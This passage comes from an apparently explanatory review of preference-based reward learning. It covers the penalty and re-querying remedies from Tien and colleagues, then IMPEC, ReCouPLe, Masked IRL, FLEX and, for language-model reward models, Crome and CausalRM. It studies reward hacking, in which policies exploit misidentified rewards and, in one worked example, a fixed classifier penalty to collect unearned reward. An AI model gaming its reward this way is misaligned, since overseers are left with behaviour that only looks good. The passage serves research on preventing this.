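The researchers report the sum, which is 0 when the classifier can't distinguish the two sets. A sum of 4.7 means average log-odds of about 2.4 on each side, or odds of roughly 11 to 1. If the sets don't overlap, the true value is infinite and the estimate depends on how the classifier was trained, so a very large number shows little more than that the policy has moved outside the data.

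The table gives this sum for reward models with and without one of three handicaps.

| Task | Handicap | KL without it | KL with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itch Scratching | Distractor inputs | 8.6 | 18.7 |
| Feeding | Distractor inputs | 7.0 | 4.7 |
| Feeding | Hidden causes | 4.7 | 45.7 |
| Feeding | Noisy labels | 4.7 | 13.2 |
| Reacher, 7,140 comparisons | Noisy labels | 6.8 | 8.9 |
| Reacher, 52,326 comparisons | Noisy labels | 7.4 | 6.7 |

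Handicaps such as distractors or noisy labels in the reward model usually made the policy stray further from the training data. In Feeding, however, the policy strayed less with distractors, which fits the finding that removing them did not help there. Noisy labels also slightly reduced the shift in Reacher with the larger data set.

A large shift isn't necessarily bad, because a good policy also differs from data full of mistakes. If each of the six noise levels supplied a sixth of the data, a policy identical to the expert would have a KL(q‖p) of at most log 6, or about 1.8, since everything it does is in the data. KL(p‖q) has no such limit, because most of the data come from noisy behaviour that the expert rarely shows. The sum of the two therefore penalises a policy for avoiding the mistakes in its training data. Reporting KL(q‖p) separately would give a better warning that a policy is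 behaving in ways the reward model has no examples of.

Network size is a similar exception. Adding a fourth layer of 256 units raised the sum from 22.2 to 88.9 in Reacher, where the largest network produced worse policies, and from 4.7 to 9.9 in Feeding, where larger networks produced better policies.

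## Training methods that reduce reliance on spurious cues

Tien and colleagues found that, in their robot tasks, misidentified rewards drove policies into states missing from the reward model's training data. They tried keeping the policy close to that data and collecting new data from the states the policy visited, but neither worked.

### A penalty for leaving the training data

To keep the policy close, they subtracted a penalty from the learned reward:

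reward = learned reward − λ · (estimated KL divergence)

The researchers got the estimate from the kind of classifier they had used to measure distribution shift, which they trained beforehand on the behaviour of an earlier policy. They tried values of λ from 0.01 to 10, and none helped. The policies did even worse than before, which the researchers attributed to the agent exploiting the classifier as well as the reward model.

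The classifier was probably easy to exploit because it stayed fixed while the agent trained. A true KL divergence is never negative, but the output of a classifier trained on an old policy can be. Suppose the old policy in Reacher spun the arm at a velocity of 45, and the classifier learned a linear rule, with log-odds of 6 at a velocity of 45, 0 at rest and −6 at −45. If the penalty applies at every step and λ is 1, subtracting −6 adds 6 to the agent's reward at each step when it spins at −45. At 0.02 reward per unit of velocity, the reward model would subtract only 0.9.

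Retraining the classifier during reinforcement learning, as adversarial imitation does, would remove this bonus. But a policy that stays close to the training data isn't necessarily good, since most of that data came from policies that acted partly at random. Tien and colleagues still think a better version of the penalty could work.

### Fifty rounds of new comparisons

For the other remedy, the researchers trained a reward model and a policy as before, then sampled 10 trajectories from the policy. The program that supplied the labels compared these with each other and with all the original trajectories. They added the new comparisons to the data, trained the reward model for 10 more epochs and the policy for 100 more iterations, and repeated the cycle 50 times. Test error stayed very low, but the policy's true return and success rate stayed poor.

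The paper gives no explanation for this. There may have been too few new comparisons at first. With the largest data set, a round would add 3,285 comparisons to the original 52,326, or about 6%. Ten trajectories from one policy also tend to look alike, so they mostly teach the model that one particular behaviour is bad. The policy can then switch to another behaviour that the model overrates.

The result conflicts with findings by Christiano's and Ibarz's teams that continued labelling kept exploitation in check. Those teams trained the reward model and policy together from early on, whereas Tien's policy had already learned to exploit the reward before the first correction. Tien and colleagues call their experiment preliminary, and it doesn't show that repeated querying fails in general.

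### Choosing which trajectories to compare

A judge's time is limited, so it makes sense to ask about the trajectories that best distinguish a cause from its correlate. Chen and colleagues built a method that does this, Information-Guided Preference Chain (IMPEC), and tested it on Confusing Minigrid, their benchmark of six grid-world tasks. In three of the tasks, the misleading cue is the still water in the agent's glass. In the others, it is the usual position of the goal or the usual colour of the key.

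IMPEC keeps a ranked chain of trajectories, with equally good ones sharing a place. It adds to the chain as follows:

1. It trains a reward model on an initial set of random comparisons. The model is a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value, so that sampling the weights gives several different reward models.
2. It calculates, for each recorded trajectory, how much its place in the chain would reveal about the weights, and picks the most informative one.
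3. A judge compares this trajectory with a few in the chain until its place is clear. The reward model's own guess narrows the search.
4. The program works out the trajectory's comparisons with everything else in the chain, and the reward model trains on them.

The measure in the second step is information gain. With M sampled reward models (10 in the experiments), it is approximately

I = (1/M) Σᵢ Σₖ Pᵢ(k) · log[Pᵢ(k) / P̄(k)]

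where Pᵢ(k) is the probability, according to model i, that the trajectory belongs at place k, and P̄(k) is the average of these probabilities over all the sampled models.

Suppose one sampled model rewards reaching the goal and another rewards still water. A trajectory that goes straight to the goal and stops there comes first in the chain under both models, so its information gain is 0. A trajectory that stops in a far corner comes last under the goal model and first under the water model. If both models are certain, their average probability is ½ for first place and ½ for last, and the information gain is log 2, or 0.69, the maximum for two models. IMPEC therefore asks the judge about the corner trajectory, and the answer rules out the water model.

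IMPEC chooses from existing data, so this works only if somebody has recorded such a trajectory. Chen and colleagues generated their data with an almost random policy, a half-trained one and an expert. They limited trajectories with low returns to 10% of the data, reasoning that failures are costly in the real world. They also included a task in which obstacles appear at random and sometimes stop the agent, so the water settles away from the goal.

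Ranking 30 trajectories in a chain by binary search takes at most 119 answers and determines all 435 comparisons among them. But one wrong answer can also produce many wrong labels. If the best trajectory loses its first comparison, with the middle one of a 29-trajectory chain, it is wrongly ranked below at least 15 others. Chen and colleagues kept the noise in their labels low and list sensitivity to noise as a limitation.

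The table shows the means and standard deviations, over five seeds, of the true returns of policies trained on the learned rewards. The p-values are for the hypothesis that IMPEC does better than standard preference learning. Both methods received the same number of answers from the judge, 300 in the easier tasks and 600 in Lava-Position and Go to Door.

| Task | Misleading cue | Standard method | IMPEC | p-value |
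|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Still water | 12.90 ± 8.20 | 18.13 ± 2.15 | 0.10 |
| Dynamic Obstacles | Still water | 7.17 ± 6.56 | 11.78 ± 2.82 | 0.09 |
| Lava | Still water | 8.70 ± 12.83 | 17.65 ± 1.97 | 0.08 |
| Lava-Position | Position of the goal | 3.51 ± 1.26 | 7.21 ± 2.20 | 0.01 |
| Fetch | Colour of the key | 10.60 ± 2.85 | 11.52 ± 1.17 | 0.26 |
| Go to Door | Position of the door | 1.58 ± 0.31 | 1.67 ± 0.53 | 0.37 |

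IMPEC had the higher mean in every task, but only Lava-Position had a p-value below 0.05. With six tests, a common correction requires a p-value below 0.008, and none of the six was that low. In Go to Door, every method did badly. Two older methods of choosing comparisons, which don't build a chain, were often no better than choosing at random.

A larger experiment with 25 seeds counted a run as a failure if the final policy's average return was 10 or less. The standard method failed in 6 runs and IMPEC in 2 (p = 0.082). IMPEC failed in 4 runs without the information-gain rule and in 6 with the rule but no chain. The chain therefore seems to matter at least as much as the rule's choice of trajectories, though differences of two or four runs are small.

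More data also helped the standard method. It still failed occasionally with 900 comparisons and matched IMPEC's consistency only with 1,500. Chen and colleagues describe this as ten times IMPEC's data, since IMPEC started from 150 comparisons. But IMPEC used another 150 answers to build its chain, so it reduced the judge's time by a factor of five.

### Asking for reasons

Hwang and colleagues developed ReCouPLe, a method in which the judge also gives a short reason for each preference between two trajectories, such as "the cube is larger". A frozen language model turns the task description into a vector θ and the reason into a vector ψ. A trainable network turns each trajectory into a vector φ of the same length, and the predicted return is the dot product φ·θ.

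ReCouPLe splits φ into a part that points along the reason and a part at right angles to it:

φ∥ = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ

φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

The predicted return then splits into r∥ = φ∥·θ, which the reason explains, and r⊥ = φ⊥·θ, which it doesn't. Three losses train the network:

- The reason loss is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, but with r∥ as the predicted return, so the part explained by the reason has to account for the preference.
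- The consistency loss discourages r⊥ from explaining the preference and has two versions. ReCouPLe-EC penalises any difference in r⊥ between the two trajectories. ReCouPLe-IC only encourages the difference in r∥ to exceed the difference in r⊥, and adds the Bradley–Terry loss for the whole return.
- The ratio loss applies when r∥ makes up more than a set share of the return, which stops the network from putting everything into the part explained by the reason.

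In an invented two-dimensional example, ψ = (1, 0) and θ = (0.8, 0.6). The preferred clip has φ = (3, 2) and the other has φ = (1, 0), so r∥ is 2.4 for the preferred clip and 0.8 for the other, while r⊥ is 1.2 and 0. ReCouPLe-EC adds a penalty that is zero only when both clips have the same r⊥, and here it is 1.2² = 1.44. ReCouPLe-IC tolerates the r⊥ difference of 1.2 more readily because the r∥ difference is larger, at 1.6.

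These losses don't specify what "larger" means, and the trajectory encoder starts without any link between words and measurements. If the large cube were always red, the encoder could represent redness along the direction of ψ and fit every label. Training on several tasks with the same reason should prevent this, because if the large cube is red in one task and blue in another, size is the simplest feature that fits both. All the published results for ReCouPLe come from models trained on at least two tasks, and in the tests with misleading colours, the colour scheme always differed between tasks.

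### Swapping the colours

Hwang and colleagues tested ReCouPLe in ManiSkill, a robot simulator, where an arm had to pick up, push, place or pull the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red in Pick and Pull and always blue in Place and Push. In the test, these colours were swapped. The reward model received either measurements, including each cube's size and colour, or camera images.

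The table shows how often each model gave the higher reward to the trajectory with the larger cube after the swap, averaged over three seeds. The models trained on all four tasks together, except in the rows marked "one task". "Reason as extra loss" is a simpler method that also trains on the reasons but doesn't split the reward.

| Input | Method | Pick | Push | Place | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
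| Measurements | Standard, one task | 0.540 | 0.987 | 0.830 | 0.867 |
| Measurements | Standard | 0.707 | 1.000 | 0.840 | 0.907 |
| Measurements | Reason as extra loss | 0.700 | 0.980 | 0.807 | 0.913 |
| Measurements | ReCouPLe-EC | 0.773 | 1.000 | 0.880 | 0.860 |
| Measurements | ReCouPLe-IC | 0.600 | 1.000 | 0.807 | 0.867 |
| Images | Standard, one task | 0.167 | 0.610 | 0.460 | 0.053 |
| Images | Standard | 0.533 | 0.867 | 0.833 | 0.587 |
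| Images | Reason as extra loss | 0.807 | 0.967 | 0.947 | 0.833 |
| Images | ReCouPLe-EC | 0.960 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.980 |
| Images | ReCouPLe-IC | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.987 |

The image results are the stronger evidence. A model that relied entirely on colour would get every swapped pair wrong. The standard model trained only on Pull got 95% of them wrong, while ReCouPLe got nearly all of them right.

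With measurements, colour misled the standard models less, and they were mostly right even after the swap. ReCouPLe-EC averaged 0.878 over the four tasks, against 0.864 for the standard model. Its advantage was clearer when the models trained on only two tasks, where it scored 0.820 against 0.600 in Pick and 0.940 against 0.820 in Place. Removing the consistency loss lowered ReCouPLe's four-task average to 0.745, so splitting the reward alone is not enough.

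In the two-task experiment with measurements, increasing the data of the same kind from 200 to 2,000 comparisons per task raised the standard model's accuracy in Pick only from 0.573 to 0.693, while ReCouPLe-EC's rose from 0.733 to 0.913. Judges wouldn't have to explain every choice, since ReCouPLe-EC still reached 0.783 in Pick with reasons for only a quarter of 1,000 comparisons. Replacing the single reason with 16 paraphrases raised its accuracy from 0.820 to 0.867.

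### When each version does worse

ReCouPLe-IC did worse than ReCouPLe-EC in the ManiSkill tests with measurements. The trajectories in each pair differed mainly in which cube the robot moved, so ReCouPLe-EC's strict rule that everything else must count equally did no harm. Trajectories in real comparisons differ in more ways. If one is better because of its grip but is also faster, ReCouPLe-EC penalises the model for giving any credit to the speed.

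Hwang and colleagues tested this with Meta-World, another set of simulated robot tasks. They trained on three tasks, Push, Push-Wall and Pick-Place-Wall, and tested on a fourth, Pick-Place. A program compared the trajectories by their true return. As the reason for each preference, it picked a component of the reward at random, favouring those in which the preferred trajectory had the greatest lead.

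| Task | Standard | Reason as extra loss | ReCouPLe-EC | ReCouPLe-IC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 0.873 | 0.870 | 0.863 | 0.893 |
| Push-Wall | 0.893 | 0.900 | 0.843 | 0.823 |
| Pick-Place-Wall | 0.577 | 0.647 | 0.650 | 0.657 |
| Pick-Place (new task) | 0.547 | 0.553 | 0.663 | 0.627 |

Both versions transferred to the new task better than the standard model did, but 66% is not far above the 50% expected from random guessing, and the test had only 100 comparisons per task. Both also did worse than the standard model in Push-Wall. The paper says that ReCouPLe-IC was slightly more accurate overall in this setting, but the averages over the four tasks are 0.750 for IC and 0.755 for EC.

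Another Meta-World test better supports the paper's claim. In Push, the background was blue in the preferred trajectories and grey in the others, and in Push-Wall the colors were reversed. After the researchers swapped the backgrounds, ReCouPLe-IC had an accuracy of 0.793 in Push and 0.900 in Push-Wall, compared with 0.713 and 0.760 for ReCouPLe-EC and 0.367 and 0.227 for the standard model.

Policies trained on ReCouPLe's rewards also succeeded more often than those trained on the other rewards. However, they learned offline, from recorded trajectories that the reward model had scored, so they had less opportunity to find strange behaviour that the reward model overrates, such as the spinning arm in Reacher. Programs supplied all the preferences and reasons, and Hwang and colleagues note that people's reasons may be noisy or costly to collect.

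### Changing an input that shouldn't matter

Counterfactual augmentation adds training examples in which the cue changes but the cause stays the same. In the earlier example of the coins and the lamp, with weights (0.5, 0.5), suppose we remove the flashes from a clip with three coins and three flashes, then label the original and edited clips a tie. The model predicts returns of 3 and 1.5, so it gives the original clip a probability of 0.82 instead of 0.5. Both clips have three coins, so the gradient lowers only the lamp's weight. ReWiND's reversed videos work similarly, by breaking the link between progress and elapsed time.

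Someone still has to decide which inputs to change. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, leave this decision to a language model. (Minyoung Hwang, who led this work, is not the Minjune Hwang who led the work on ReCouPLe.) They train a reward on demonstrations that come with an instruction, such as "Stay away from the laptop". The language model receives the instruction and a description of the robot's measurements, and marks each measurement as relevant (m = 1) or irrelevant (m = 0). Training then adds a second loss to the usual one for demonstrations:

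λ · Σ_s Σ_j (1 − m_j) · |r(s with measurement j changed) − r(s)|

The change adds a random number between 0 and 1 to one measurement at a time. Training therefore penalizes the reward model for any irrelevant measurement that affects its output.

In the coin example, changing the number of flashes by a random amount between 0 and 1 adds a penalty that averages half the size of the lamp's weight. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the sum of the two weights, so training can reduce the lamp's weight to 0 and raise the weight on coins to 1 without fitting the comparisons any worse. An ordinary penalty on large weights instead splits the weight evenly between the lamp and the coins.

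The researchers preferred this to setting the irrelevant measurements to zero, because zeroing would delete useful information completely if the language model made a mistake. They also used the language model to clarify vague instructions. If the person says only "Stay away", the model compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and infers what the person was avoiding.

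They tested the method on a robot arm that hands over a mug, with 19 measurements of the positions and rotations of the arm, a table, a laptop and a person. They report results up to 15% better than earlier methods that use language, with up to 4.7 times less data. The method needs measurements with names that a language model can interpret. Camera images don't have these, and colour did the most damage in the ManiSkill tests when the inputs were images.

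### Correcting the list of features

Another way to use language is to let the user correct the reward's inputs after watching the robot. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) introduces FLEX, in which the reward is a weighted sum of named features, such as the distance to the laptop. When the user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model adds the distance to the laptop if it is missing, then widens that feature to cover all electronics, and finally removes features that no longer seem relevant, such as the distance to a bowl. The robot then estimates the weights from demonstrations.

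The experiments compared FLEX with ALGAE, an earlier method that can only add features. In a 9 by 9 grid world, with the true reward rescaled so that 1 was the best possible behaviour and 0 the worst, ALGAE scored 1.00 when the feature list's only flaw was a missing feature, 0.59 when an existing feature was too narrow, and 0.95 when the only flaw was an irrelevant feature. The last score was presumably high because the demonstrations were enough to give the irrelevant feature a weight near 0. Spurious features may do much more harm when demonstrations are few or, as in the lamp example, always contain the cue. The paper reports consistently higher rewards for FLEX than for the other methods, including on a real robot arm.

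### The same idea in language models

Reward models for chatbots often favour long answers or a particular style, because these features correlate with quality in the training data. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) counters this with a method called Crome. A language model lists the qualities that should matter, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites answers to make them better or worse on one of them. Crome also pairs existing answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie, since neither answers it. The method does not require anyone to name the spurious cues. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, Crome raised the accuracy of one model from 81.2% to 87.8%, with most of the gain on safety and reasoning questions. CausalRM, from *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, instead splits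 the model's internal representation into two parts, computes the reward from only one, and trains the other to contain nothing that predicts the preference. Its rewards hardly varied with the length of an answer. When the researchers added a stock opening phrase to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones, CausalRM lost 1.7 points of accuracy and a standard model lost 11.4. It is not obvious why the split should keep length out of the reward, though, because length predicts preferences in such data, so training would also push it out of the part not used for the reward.

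### What a person has to supply

Masking the score, removing distractor inputs and shuffling video frames all require someone to identify the cue beforehand. TRAIL's discriminator constraint requires recordings that differ only in ways irrelevant to the task. Most methods in this table have different requirements.

| Method | What people supply | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| New comparisons from the current policy | Judgements throughout training | The corrections outpace the policy's search for errors |
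| IMPEC | Comparisons chosen by the program | The recorded data include cases where cue and cause separate |
| ReCouPLe | Reasons for at least some comparisons | The same reason applies across tasks in which the cue differs |
| Masked IRL | Demonstrations with instructions | The inputs have meaningful names, and the language model judges their relevance correctly |
| FLEX | Spoken corrections and demonstrations | The user notices the mistake and can describe it |
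| Crome | Ordinary preference data | A language model can list and edit the qualities that matter |

Judges can usually name the reason for a preference more easily than a spurious cue. A judge who prefers the larger cube knows that size was the reason, but may never have noticed that the larger cube was always red. Giving reasons also adds little work if a quarter of the comparisons is enough, as in the ManiSkill test. IMPEC requires even less work because the judge doesn't have to explain anything, but the recordings must already contain something like the agent that stops in a corner.

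Naming the cause doesn't help when the reward model uses the right input in the wrong way. In Tien's Feeding task, "the spoon is closer to the mouth" would be a correct reason for many preferences. An instruction to bring the spoon to the mouth would mark the distance as relevant, so the loss in Masked IRL would not penalize the reward model for using it. A reward based on the signed distance would be consistent with both the reason and the instruction, so correcting it would still require recordings with the spoon behind the patient's head.
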